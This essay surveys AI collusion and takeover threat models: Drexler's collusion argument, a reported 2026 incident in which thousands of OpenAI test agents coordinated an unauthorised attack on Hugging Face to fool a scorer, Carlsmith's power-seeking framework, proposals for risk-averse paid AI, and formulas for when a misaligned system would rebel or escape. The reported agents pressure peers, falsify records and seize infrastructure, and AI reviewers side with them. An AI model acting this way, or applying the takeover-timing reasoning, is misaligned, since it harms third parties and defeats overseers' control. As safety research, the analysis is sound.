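In 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the researcher Eric Drexler disputed a common assumption among people who worry about AI takeover, that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. In his view, collusion is easier when only a few systems need to take part, when the plan can succeed even if one defects, and when the systems are alike and can communicate freely. It is also easier when they deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. Developers can make collusion harder by arranging the opposite conditions.

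For example, a city might ask five AI systems to design a flood barrier and five others, trained separately, to find faults in the designs. The systems can't message each other, and each answers one question with no memory of earlier ones. A weakness that a designer hides goes unreported only if every critic misses it or keeps quiet. If all five critics notice it and each independently has a 50% chance of keeping quiet, it goes unreported about 3% of the time.

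Drexler thinks developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build systems this way. Competing proposals give better answers, independent critics catch mistakes, and limited communication keeps a large system manageable. People would still choose between the proposals. He claims that some arrangements make collusion a losing strategy, so one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him.

The standard objection is that if twenty systems are much smarter than people and would all gain by cooperating, they will find a way to do it that their designers missed. This is a serious objection, but intelligence doesn't remove every obstacle. A system that can't send messages, doesn't know which other systems exist and can't tell what time it is has little ability to coordinate with them. The objection is stronger for agents that work online for weeks and talk to other agents, which are the systems companies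 most want to sell.

Diversity among models is also hard to achieve, since different companies' models already make some of the same errors. Copies of one model might treat each other as extensions of themselves and never betray one another. Developers could respond by counting matching reports from ten copies as a single report. They could also restart a copy from a saved state and ask it the same question in different circumstances to catch it lying.

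Adding more AI systems makes a plot harder if every system has to keep quiet, but it can make a plot easier if a fixed number of participants is enough. Suppose that each system independently has a 30% chance of being willing to join, that three are enough, and that none reports the plot. A group of five then has a 16% chance of containing enough willing systems, and a group of ten has a 62% chance. Dictators similarly keep their inner circles small so that fewer people are in a position to plot against them.

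A conflict also might not set all the AI systems against humanity. If the systems' goals differ, one of them might prefer to join people against another, especially if it is partly aligned. But people may be poor partners, because the systems might be better than people at predicting and checking each other's behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents acted together without permission. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service.

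METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used this channel to ask for help, and within six hours 76 agents were posting messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

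The agents already had a way to work out the answers to their tasks. But they believed that the test's automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the scorer worked. METR later judged that understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive, although an early report by Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

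OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of contacting each other came from training that taught models to work in teams.

### How the attack spread

At first, about 20% of the agents on the message board took part in the attack. On 11 July, one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share quickly rose to over 90%, although some agents may have taken part only briefly. This looks like a cascade in which one visible success was enough to get most agents to join.

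But the agents may have been responding to the opportunity more than to each other. METR had AI tools label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed. The tools labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had received an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers. Most agents therefore had their own reason to join once they learned of a way in from the message board. METR did not check these labels in detail.

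Pressure from other agents changed some decisions. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and it complied. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals didn't stop the attack, because hundreds of others were willing to continue. A single refusal can stop a cascade when agents' thresholds for joining (how many others must join first) are evenly spread, but it makes little difference when almost all the thresholds are low.

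By Drexler's account, the conditions were close to ideal for collusion. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, they had days to work together, and they could see each other's results. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether separately trained systems would collude, but it does show how hard it can be to restrict communication. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it wiped an earlier message board without realising its significance, and the agents had new ones within days. On 8 July, they started two separate boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first.

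The agents also cooperated more readily than a group of selfish systems would. METR saw no sign of agents free-riding on others' work, and explicit trades were rare. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agreed to do this, then tried to delay, and seems to have given in after another agent pressed it to keep its word. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them, though a signature doesn't ensure that the sender will keep a promise.

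### Why the attack was not a bid for power

The agents were trying to pass a test. One of the main organisers hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and seemed to lose interest when the others found none. At least 20% of the agents in the records wanted to falsify the record of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

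The attack still involved a limited form of influence-seeking. The labelling tools classed 66 of the 100 agents as interested in getting shared infrastructure or login details. OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected whatever access might be useful to the group. By 19 July, agents had gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. They seem to have wanted power as a means to a narrow goal, and nothing in the reports suggests that they planned to keep it from people permanently. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

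The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own runs is harder to interpret. A system that wanted power for itself would have a strong reason to keep running. But a group of copies with a shared goal could lose some members and still pursue it, so the same willingness would make a real takeover attempt more dangerous.

The agents also had little reason to fear getting caught. OpenAI ran this test without its usual safeguards or its monitoring of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which seems fair, but the high participation rate comes from an unusually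 permissive setting. The rate also leaves out the great majority of the agents OpenAI started, which never used the message board.

### Whether AI systems would report each other

None of the refusals that OpenAI describes included a warning to its staff, who traced the attack only after a security alert on 19 July. The agents had no reward for reporting and may not have had an obvious way to do it. Their silence is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if developers rewarded reporting and gave them an obvious way to do it.

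The investigation itself gives another reason for concern. METR had six days to read about 1,300 very long records, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no specific evidence that the reviewers lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. Poor judgement could explain the mistakes as well as loyalty could, but either would make a monitor unreliable.

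Controlled experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could put agents in a simulated company, show them that zero, three or nine others had started breaking the rules, and record whether each agent broke the rules, refrained or told a person. They could repeat the test with copies of one model, with models from different developers, and with a reward for reporting. If agents broke the rules as often when no others had as when nine had, opportunity would explain more than imitation. The researchers would have to publish the full distribution of joining thresholds, meaning how many others each agent had to see breaking the rules before it did the same, because two groups with almost the same average threshold can behave in opposite ways.

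## How attitudes to risk decide whether a takeover attempt is worthwhile

A misaligned system that could take part in a takeover attempt might decide that the attempt isn't worth the risk, even if it badly wants power. The decision depends on the chance of success and on what the system would get from winning, from losing and from leaving people in control. It also depends on how the system weighs a gamble against a sure gain, so two systems can decide differently even if they have the same chance of success and would get the same from each outcome.

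### The break-even probability

Economists use a utility function, U, to describe how much someone values an outcome. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worthwhile by the system's own goals when

p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(fail) > U(cooperate).

The left side is the average value of trying, and the right side is the value of continuing to work for people. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which an attempt beats continued cooperation:

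p* = (U(cooperate) − U(fail)) / (U(win) − U(fail)).

Suppose a system cares only about its share x of the world's resources. A successful takeover gives it everything (x = 1), a failed attempt gives it nothing (x = 0), and cooperating gives it a hundredth (x = 0.01). These payoffs, like the other made-up numbers in this section, are illustrations, not forecasts.

The shape of U expresses the system's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral system has U = x, so it attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 1%. With U = √x, each extra bit of resources is worth less than the one before. A hundredth of all resources is then worth a tenth as much as all of them, so p* is 10%. With U = 1 − e^(−100x), value levels off so quickly that the first hundredth provides about 63% of all the value the system could get, so p* is about 63%. A system with U = x² likes risk, because each extra bit of resources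 is worth more to it than the one before, and it would attempt a takeover with a chance of one in ten thousand.

| Utility of a share x | p* if cooperation gives 1% | p* if cooperation gives 5% | Share needed to buy off a system with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01% | 0.25% | 89% |
| x | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| √x | 10% | 22% | 64% |
| 1 − e^(−100x) | 63% | 99.3% | 1.6% |

If people offer 5% instead of 1%, the highest chance of failure that the most risk-averse system will tolerate falls from 37% to less than 1%. The risk-neutral system still attacks if its chance of success is above 5%. A modest offer can therefore make a large difference, but only to a system that is already risk-averse.

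The risk-neutral system's p* of 1% assumes that a failed attempt is worth zero to it. If failure instead leaves it with half of what cooperation would have given it, p* falls to 0.5%. If failure is as bad for the system as cooperation is good, p* rises to about 2%. If people are going to delete the system next week whether it cooperates or tries and fails, it gets nothing from cooperating, so any chance of success above zero is enough, whatever its attitude to risk.

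Having to share the gains with allies can also make a takeover attempt less worthwhile. If ten systems would divide the world equally after winning, p* rises from 1% to 10% for the risk-neutral system and from 10% to 32% for the system with U = √x. It stays at 63% for the most risk-averse system, because a tenth of the world satisfies it almost completely. So although strong risk aversion makes a system reluctant to join a takeover attempt, it also makes the gains easier to divide.

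### What else the system wants

Real systems may want things besides resources, and may object to some ways of getting resources. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) lists conditions an AI must meet before it would rationally try to take over. It has to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them. Takeover also has to be among the plans it considers, and people with everyday goals don't usually consider seizing power to achieve them. The system also has to care about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it.

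If all of this holds, five factors decide whether its best takeover plan beats its best alternative:

- satisfaction, or how much it values the best option without a takeover;
- ambition, or how much it values having taken over, leaving aside how it got there;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
- its chance of success;
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.

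In the formula, satisfaction is U(cooperate), failure aversion lowers U(fail), and U(win) is roughly ambition minus inhibition. Suppose getting everything is worth 1 to the risk-neutral system. If it dislikes the steps needed for a takeover by 0.5, the chance of success it requires, p*, rises from 1% to 2%. If it dislikes them by 0.9, p* is 10%, and at 0.99 or more, no chance of success is high enough.

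In a later essay, Carlsmith applies these factors to an employee who has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company. She would have to spend the money on the run under a false name, so it is worth less to her than $10 million at home. She would also have to lie to get it, and she may like her job. The company can make theft less attractive by improving its security or paying her better, and her parents may have taught her that stealing is wrong. Carlsmith thinks alignment research has concentrated too much on systems that people could trust with any amount of power, or on defences that work however bad a system's motives are. Most people stay honest through some combination of motives and circumstances, and he expects a similar combination to be useful for AI.

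### Why older arguments could ignore the gamble

Older arguments for AI risk seldom discuss these trade-offs. Carlsmith says this is because they concern a system that could take over very easily, almost certainly, and in many different ways. Such a system doesn't need to worry about failure, and if it has scruples about one route, it can choose another. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

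In Bostrom's example, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can check again and again that the paperclip exists. But suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and people would destroy it if the takeover failed. Even if a successful takeover made the AI completely sure, it would need a 99.9% chance of success to break even.

Whether a takeover is worthwhile also depends on what kind of takeover is available. A system might like to control a flourishing world but see no value in controlling one if it had to destroy the cities and factories to win. Its other wishes may also give it reasons not to try. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and also to spend the week with his family. A month-long campaign to conquer the world would help him make the paperclip, but he would miss the week with his family.

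Carlsmith says his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of moving too quickly from the claim that power is useful to the conclusion that AI would seek it, and he lists several critics who had said so earlier. He still finds the argument very worrying for systems that can take over easily. For weaker systems, he thinks whether they would seek power depends on details that the older arguments left out.

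### Objections to the framework

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* claims that older arguments assume a takeover would be rational for the AI. One reader objected that the arguments conclude this rather than assume it. The reader is right about the logic, but the conclusion depends on the premise that takeover is easy, which was Carlsmith's point.

Matthew Barnett thought Carlsmith had missed the best reason for optimism. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its services, get rich and buy an enormous number of them, so a violent takeover is worthwhile only if it offers better prospects than trade. War is wasteful, and other AI systems that would lose from the takeover would help resist it. A plot could also leak, and the penalty for losing might be severe. Barnett added that people with different values live side by side without constantly trying to conquer each other.

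Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the framework counts this as satisfaction, the value of the best peaceful option. If a risk-neutral system could get 30% of the world's resources through lawful trade, it would need more than a 30% chance of winning before it fought. But a system may expect almost nothing from lawful trade if it is one of thousands or if its developer keeps everything the system earns. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because few people could conquer the world and most people dislike large gambles.

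Erich Grunewald, another reader, pointed to the Neanderthals. Modern humans also stood to lose from violence, had no single leader and could have traded with them, yet the Neanderthals died out, largely because of what humans did. Barnett accepted that a less capable population sometimes disappears this way, but denied that it happens by default. The example shows that a population can be displaced without anyone choosing to gamble on a war.

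Barnett was also less worried about AI systems that gain power peacefully and lawfully, and thought such a future might be good. Cotton-Barratt agreed that a world run largely by AI could be desirable, but feared that the systems might legally reduce people's rights and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. Such an outcome is still a takeover if people would reject the systems' goals and can't reverse it, so a system that prefers lawful means is safe only if those means don't lead to one.

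### From basic drives to bargaining

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In a 2010 paper, Carl Shulman examined what these "basic AI drives" mean for catastrophic risks. A system could acquire resources by attacking people or by trading with them, so the drive to acquire resources doesn't determine which it will do.

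In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon presented joint work that she credited mostly to Shulman. Her example is a young AI in a sealed computer that gives itself an 80% chance of success if it tries to escape. With the utility functions in the table, a risk-neutral AI would stay put only if offered at least 80% of everything, while the most risk-averse one would stay for 1.6%.

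In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained why AI might take risks that people and governments usually avoid. Few people would stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Extra money or land is worth less to them the more they already have. If utility is the square root of wealth, for example, an even chance of doubling your wealth or losing it all has only 71% of the expected utility of keeping what you have. An AI need not value resources this way, so it could be more willing to gamble for control of the world.

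### Training systems to prefer a small wage

If caution about large gambles is part of what keeps people from trying to seize power, developers could try to give AI systems the same caution. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. They want developers to train systems that get less and less value from additional resources, and to pay them for their work, so that even a misaligned system would prefer its wage to a risky rebellion.

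They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α says how risk-averse it is. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and give it enormous wealth, while failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects people to pay it an amount y with probability q. It then prefers to cooperate if q × (1 − e^(−αy)) is greater than p, which means that

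y > (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance of payment, the system cooperates for about $393. If it puts the chance of payment at 60%, it needs $179, and at 90% only $81. But no payment is large enough if the chance of payment is no higher than the chance of successful rebellion, so the proposal depends much more on whether the system trusts people to pay than on how much they offer.

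A one-off $393 is worth about 10 cents a day to a system that discounts future income by 10% a year. Forethought suggests paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, because developers may misjudge the system's preferences and because AI systems may deserve fair treatment. The scheme could also work with systems that are far less risk-averse. A system with α = 0.000001 is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so it is close to risk-neutral in everyday choices. It would still prefer a 51% chance of $3.9 million, worth roughly $1,000 a day at the same discount rate, to an even chance of ruling the universe.

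An extremely risk-averse AI system would never attempt a takeover, but it still couldn't be trusted with money, because it might prefer a small, safe theft to work with a less certain reward. For example, it might steal $10 that it is 99% sure of getting away with instead of working for a 51% chance of $393.

The recommended function also keeps the system's attitude to gambles the same as it gets richer, unlike many other kinds of risk aversion. A system with U = √x and $100 would refuse a 50-50 bet to win $120 or lose $90, but with $10,000 it would accept, so developers who paid such a system for years would gradually make it more willing to gamble.

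### How the training would work

Developers could start by describing the desired attitude to risk in the documents they use to shape a model's character, or by rewarding cautious answers to hypothetical questions. Forethought also proposes paying the system real money. A developer might offer it a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, train it towards the choice that fits that attitude, run the lottery, and let it spend what it wins after some vetting.

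Another method adds payments to normal training. The developer sets the payments so that equal rewards always add the same amount to the system's target utility. With α = 0.01 and successes that each add 0.1 to utility, the first success would pay $10.54, the second $11.78 and the third $13.35. The payments rise because each extra dollar adds less utility. Training the system to get more reward then also pushes it towards the target attitude to risk.

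Developers could in principle train with points instead of money, which would cost nothing. But a system might learn to care about points and still care about paperclips, so it could be cautious with its points yet willing to risk everything for more paperclips. Real resources help with almost any goal, so Forethought conjectures that training on real payments would shape the system's attitude to risk when pursuing whatever it ultimately wants.

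Forethought argues that developers may be able to make a system risk-averse even if they can't give it the right goals, because risk aversion is an easier target. Judging whether a system followed an instruction across a million lines of code is hard, but checking whether it chose the right lottery takes only simple arithmetic. Many different goals are also acceptable, as long as the system pursues them cautiously. This is a reasonable argument for trying, but it assumes that a system's choices between small lotteries show how it would choose when it could take over the world.

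### Deals and rights

Besides refraining from rebelling, a risk-averse system might accept payment from developers to reveal its goals, look for security flaws, or work properly on research that it has reason to sabotage. Suppose that finishing a safety task would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral system would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while a risk-averse one with α = 0.01 would accept about $2.

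Developers often can't tell good safety research from bad when a system delivers it, so they could delay payment until they can judge the work. At a 10% discount rate, a $393 payment would have to rise to $633 if it were delayed by five years. But the system would have to believe that the company will still exist, and still care, five years from now.

The scheme also makes it harder for a rival to bribe the system. If the system thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer and at most a 50% chance of getting anything from the rival, it will refuse the rival's offer, even if that offer is the whole universe. This protection disappears if the rival becomes more trustworthy than the developer.

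It is hard for developers to earn a model's trust because they control nearly everything it sees and often test it with fake offers. Forethought suggests that companies pay reliably from the start, reserve one channel in which they never lie, and set up a team or a charitable trust with a duty to honour deals. Public records could also help, since they are harder to fake than a line in a prompt.

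In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further and propose giving AI systems legal rights. They argue that people and AI systems each have reason to strike first, even though both would do better in peace. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, each trade would make continued peace more valuable to both sides. In the formula, these rights raise U(cooperate) and make a system more certain of getting it.

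Giving AI systems rights could deter a takeover attempt even if the systems were not risk-averse, but people would have to give up much less if they were. A risk-neutral system with a 30% chance of taking over would still attempt it if its rights gave it less than 30% of everything. Unlike a wage of 10 cents, rights to own property and keep profits could also let systems lawfully build up the power that people wanted to keep from them.

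### When caution does not make a system safe

A system that is nearly certain to succeed at a takeover has little reason to accept a wage instead, however risk-averse it is. Forethought accepts this, and expects deals to work mainly with earlier systems that have a real chance of failing. Such a system may suspect that an apparent opportunity is a test, or that a monitor is watching. Under a deal, it could help people align its successors. The argument holds only if that help arrives in time, because a system that turns down poor odds this year may accept better ones later.

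Cooperation can also be the riskier choice, but a cautious system may still prefer it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe by the system's own standards, and only a successful takeover would prevent it. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. In Forethought's model, a cautious system still cooperates if it has a 51% chance of being paid, because it can use the money to make the catastrophe less bad. The chance of a catastrophe it can't make less bad is then 9.8%, slightly lower than if it rebelled.

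Whether the system cooperates depends on how likely it is to be able to use its payment when disaster strikes. If that chance were 40% instead of 51%, cooperating would leave a 12% chance of a catastrophe that the payment did not soften, and the system would rebel. Money may be of little use to a system whose data centre is in a city under bombardment. The shocks that lower the takeover threshold could therefore also make a cautious system more willing to rebel.

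Caution can be dangerous when combined with certain goals. A system that cares only about human welfare and fears terrible outcomes might try to wipe out humanity to rule out a tiny chance of something even worse. Forethought therefore advises developers not to give welfare-maximising systems this kind of risk aversion, and to aim for systems that follow instructions within fixed rules.

A system may also care more about survival than about resources. Suppose it values continued existence at 1 and deletion at 0, and would survive a successful takeover attempt but be deleted after a failed one. Its p* is then its chance of surviving if it cooperates. If developers delete a tenth of their models each year, that chance is 35% over ten years, and a $1,000 bonus doesn't change it. A believable promise to store the system's parameters permanently might raise the chance to 95%. Developers could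 also offer computing time, which a system that wants to keep running could use directly.

If the system doubts that it will be paid, a larger offer does little to deter a takeover attempt. Suppose its utility is U = 1 − e^(−100x) and it is offered a 5% share of all resources. Then p*, the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile, is 99% if payment is certain but only 20% if the system thinks there is a one in five chance of being paid. Doubling the share would raise that 20% by less than 0.2 percentage points. A single broken promise that becomes public could therefore raise the risk of an attempt more than years of low pay would.

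Training might also fail to produce a cautious system. A system that already has ambitious goals and understands that it is in training can choose the safe option every time, then gamble once it is deployed. Forethought hopes to train for caution before systems are capable of this, since caution seems simple and quick to learn. But developers can't easily see when a system starts to have long-term plans, so they might train for caution too late.

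A sophisticated system might also abandon its caution if that caution seemed foolish. A common argument against risk aversion is that good bets pay off if you make enough of them, so a cautious investor should accept bets together that she would refuse one at a time. This argument doesn't apply to the recommended function, because a system that would refuse each of several independent bets would also refuse to take them all. Forethought adds that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, the standard model of rational choice. These properties remove some reasons for a system to change its attitude to risk, but they don't show that a real system, which would only roughly follow the function, would keep it.

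### Two objections from readers

Paying systems to admit that they are misaligned could reward misalignment. A reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* compared it to paying workers who confess to having joined a banned union, which would give others a reason to join. The reply was that the developer would pay before the system reveals its goals, for example by giving it $1,000 and letting it buy what it likes. Its purchases would then show what it wants, so it would gain nothing by pretending to have bad goals. The scheme would still need vetting strict enough to prevent dangerous purchases but loose enough that the system doesn't hide what it really wants.

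Some people have questioned whether AI systems should be risk-averse, because a risk-neutral system might attempt a takeover while its chances are still poor, and its failure would warn everyone. The reply in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* was that, on illustrative figures, a risk-neutral system would try only if its chance of success were above 1%, which is a large risk to accept for a warning. A convincing warning would also probably require an attempt that got quite far, and such attempts are more likely to succeed. If risk-averse systems revealed their goals in exchange for money, people could study confirmed cases of misalignment without taking that risk.

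The reply is strong if the training makes systems risk-averse. But if it only makes them appear cautious, people lose the early warnings and still face the later takeover attempt.

### How language models gamble

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models can learn to be risk-averse. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 32 examples of risk-averse choices, once each. The model then made risk-averse choices between gambles. It also described itself as risk-averse when asked, without any of the examples in its prompt, so its stated preferences matched its choices in this narrow sense.

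Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution with small sums carries over to enormous ones. They trained models only on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered them a safe option, which stood for cooperating with people, and a risky option with an astronomically large prize, which stood for rebelling. Before training, the Qwen3-8B model chose the safe option in about 2% of these cases. Afterwards the result depended on the method:

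| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Learning from examples of good answers | 70% |

Models from other families gave similar results. Caution about money also carried over in part to gambles over computing time and human lives.

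A rise from 2% to 70% is large, given how different the test was from the training, but it would not make a system safe. A system with a 30% chance of choosing to rebel at each of ten independent opportunities would have a 97% chance of choosing to rebel at least once. The models in the study were all small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether larger ones would generalise better or would just be better at recognising which answer the testers wanted.

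In a related test, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B to compare written answers rather than write them. It preferred the answer with the right degree of caution 99.6% of the time. Comparing answers is easier than writing one, so the two scores measure different skills. But the gap between them is still a reason not to treat a model's ability to recognise a cautious choice as evidence that it will make one.

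These experiments all asked about gambles in which the models neither won nor lost anything. A model that picks "cooperate" in a word problem may be doing the arithmetic its training rewarded, without having any preference that would guide it if it had real money. Payment may also have little effect on current models, though it often motivates people. When Meincke and colleagues (2025) promised models a tip or threatened them, the models' scores on difficult question sets generally didn't change. Perhaps the models didn't believe the offers, or perhaps they were already doing their best.

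The attack on Hugging Face is an example of real action, but it is weak evidence of agents' attitudes to risk. The agents broke into another company's systems for an uncertain benefit, which they might have done even without a taste for gambling. Most of the discussion on their message board was about tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent stuck on such a task would fail the test if it followed the rules, so it had almost nothing to lose by cheating, and its break-even probability was close to zero whether it liked risk or not. To learn how agents weigh a sure gain against a gamble, researchers would have to give them something worth keeping and then offer them a chance to risk it by cheating for more.

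## When a misaligned system would act, and how the factors combine

A misaligned system that would gain from a takeover attempt today may gain more by waiting, because its chance of success could be higher next year. But waiting is also risky, because people may replace the system or find out what it is planning in the meantime.

### Acting now or waiting

Let p be the system's chance of success if it acts now, and let h be the hazard rate at which people replace it or discover its plans. For the moment, leave out whatever the system gets from cooperating. If h is constant, a system that plans to act at time t lasts that long with a chance of e^(−ht), so the chance that it both lasts and succeeds is

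e^(−ht) × p(t).

This keeps growing with t for as long as

p′/p > h,

where p′ is the rate at which p rises. The system therefore waits while its chance of success grows faster, in percentage terms, than the rate at which it risks losing the opportunity. If its chance is 10% now and rises by two percentage points a year, p′/p is 0.2, and it waits unless h is above 0.2 a year.

A system's chance of success might follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens near 100%. On the standard S-curve with a growth rate of 1 a year, p′/p equals 1 − p, so the system waits until p = 1 − h. The table gives results for a system that starts with a 1% chance. This example, like the others in this section, illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast.

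| h, per year | Chance of success when it acts | Years it waits | Chance that it lasts that long | Chance that it lasts and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 6.8 | 51% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 5.4 | 20% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 3.7 | 7% | 2% |
| 1 or more | 1% | 0 | 100% | 1% |

A higher h makes the system act sooner and with worse odds, and makes it much less likely to last until it is ready. People therefore gain from finding and replacing misaligned systems quickly, even though this gives the systems a reason to hurry. But the last column covers only one system, and the danger starts again if people replace that system with another misaligned one.

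If the system also benefits from cooperating, it waits longer. Suppose the benefits arrive steadily until people replace the system, and let p* again be its break-even probability. It then waits while

p′ > h × (p − p*).

With h at 0.7 on the same S-curve, a risk-neutral system with a p* of 1% acts at 32% instead of 30%, while a strongly risk-averse one with a p* of 63% acts at 83%. With h at 0.1, the two systems act at 90% and 97%. A system that loses little by waiting therefore holds out for good odds whatever its attitude to risk.

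People face the same kind of choice about when to use powerful AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers a world where waiting makes it safer to deploy a superintelligent system, but other dangers could wipe out humanity in the meantime. If those dangers never decline, people who wait forever are certain to go extinct eventually, so deploying with any chance of survival is better than never deploying. For example, if the other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and the risk from deployment shrinks by 5% a year, people maximise their chance of survival by deploying when that risk has fallen to about 2%. A misaligned system that is sure to lose its place eventually is in a similar position, because even a small chance of success is better for it than waiting forever.

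### When a model knows it will be replaced

Companies retire their models regularly, and a model may know roughly when it will be retired. Barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that a model with only months left may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us" instead of waiting until it is certain to win.

The waiting rule supports this if the model doesn't know exactly when it will be replaced. A model that expects to last six months on average has an h of 2 a year, which is above the growth rate in the example, so it acts at once. If it knows the date and doesn't expect to be discovered before then, it does better to wait until the last moment. Starting from a 1% chance of success on the same S-curve, it would act with a 1.6% chance if people replaced it after six months and a 60% chance if they left it in place for five years.

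Frequent replacement looks much safer on these figures if each new model starts with low odds of success. If people use ten misaligned models in a row for six months each, and each starts from a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds over the five years is about 15%, compared with 60% for a single model. But if each model starts with the odds its predecessor had reached, perhaps because AI controls more of the economy by then, the chance rises to 94%. In that case, frequent replacement protects people only if they learn from the failed attempts.

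Barten and Martin disagree with the claim that a misaligned AI would avoid long shots and so give no early warning. They point out that a system might take a long shot because it is threatened with deletion or is overconfident, or it might not plan on a global scale and try to seize something less than global control. In the last two cases the waiting rule is a poor guide, because it assumes a system that wants control and calculates its odds well.

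They describe what a hasty attack, or "blitz", might look like. An AI that is good at hacking but not at long-term strategy escapes during development, attacks power and communication networks, and blackmails or pays people to build robots for it. Its immediate aim is to cause enough chaos to survive and gather strength. This suggests that a model with little time left may try to escape before it tries to take over. If it can copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, it lowers h and can go back to waiting.

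The cost of running the system also affects how long it waits. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that developers were getting better results by letting models think for longer, which makes each use more expensive. The host, Rob Wiblin, concluded that when the first superhuman system appears, there might not be enough computing power in the world to run the copies it would need for a rebellion. He thought the system would probably realise this.

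In that case the system has a strong reason to wait for prices to fall. Wiblin guessed that running costs might drop by a little less than a factor of ten each year. If p rose in proportion to the number of copies the system could afford, and that number grew tenfold each year, p′/p would be about 2.3, and even a system that expected to last only six months would wait. But high prices may already offer little protection, since OpenAI could run tens of thousands of agents on a single hacking test in July 2026.

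### Rivals that force haste

Competition from other AI systems could be another reason for a misaligned system to act early. The battle-royale argument, as it is sometimes called, holds that every misaligned system needs the whole world for its own goal. A system that aims to turn everything into paperclips can't share the world with one that aims to turn everything into pencils, so after defeating humanity they would have to fight until only one was left. A new version of the same system might also be a rival. If retraining changed the goal from red paperclips to blue ones, a world full of blue paperclips would have no value under the old version's goal.

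Suppose N misaligned systems, all equally strong, would fight for the prize after people lost. Each has a final chance of p/N, so each waits only while

p′/p > h + N′/N,

where N′/N is the rate at which the number of rivals grows. A growing number of rivals therefore has the same effect on a system's timing as a growing risk of discovery.

Rivals can make a quick, unreliable plan more attractive to a misaligned system than a slow, reliable one. If p, its chance of beating humanity, starts at 1% and doubles every year while the number of rivals grows by half each year, the system waits. After 6.6 years it is certain to beat humanity, but there are about 15 competitors, so its overall chance of success is almost 7%. A plan that was ready after three years and had only a 50% chance of beating humanity would raise its overall chance to 15%, because it would face fewer competitors.

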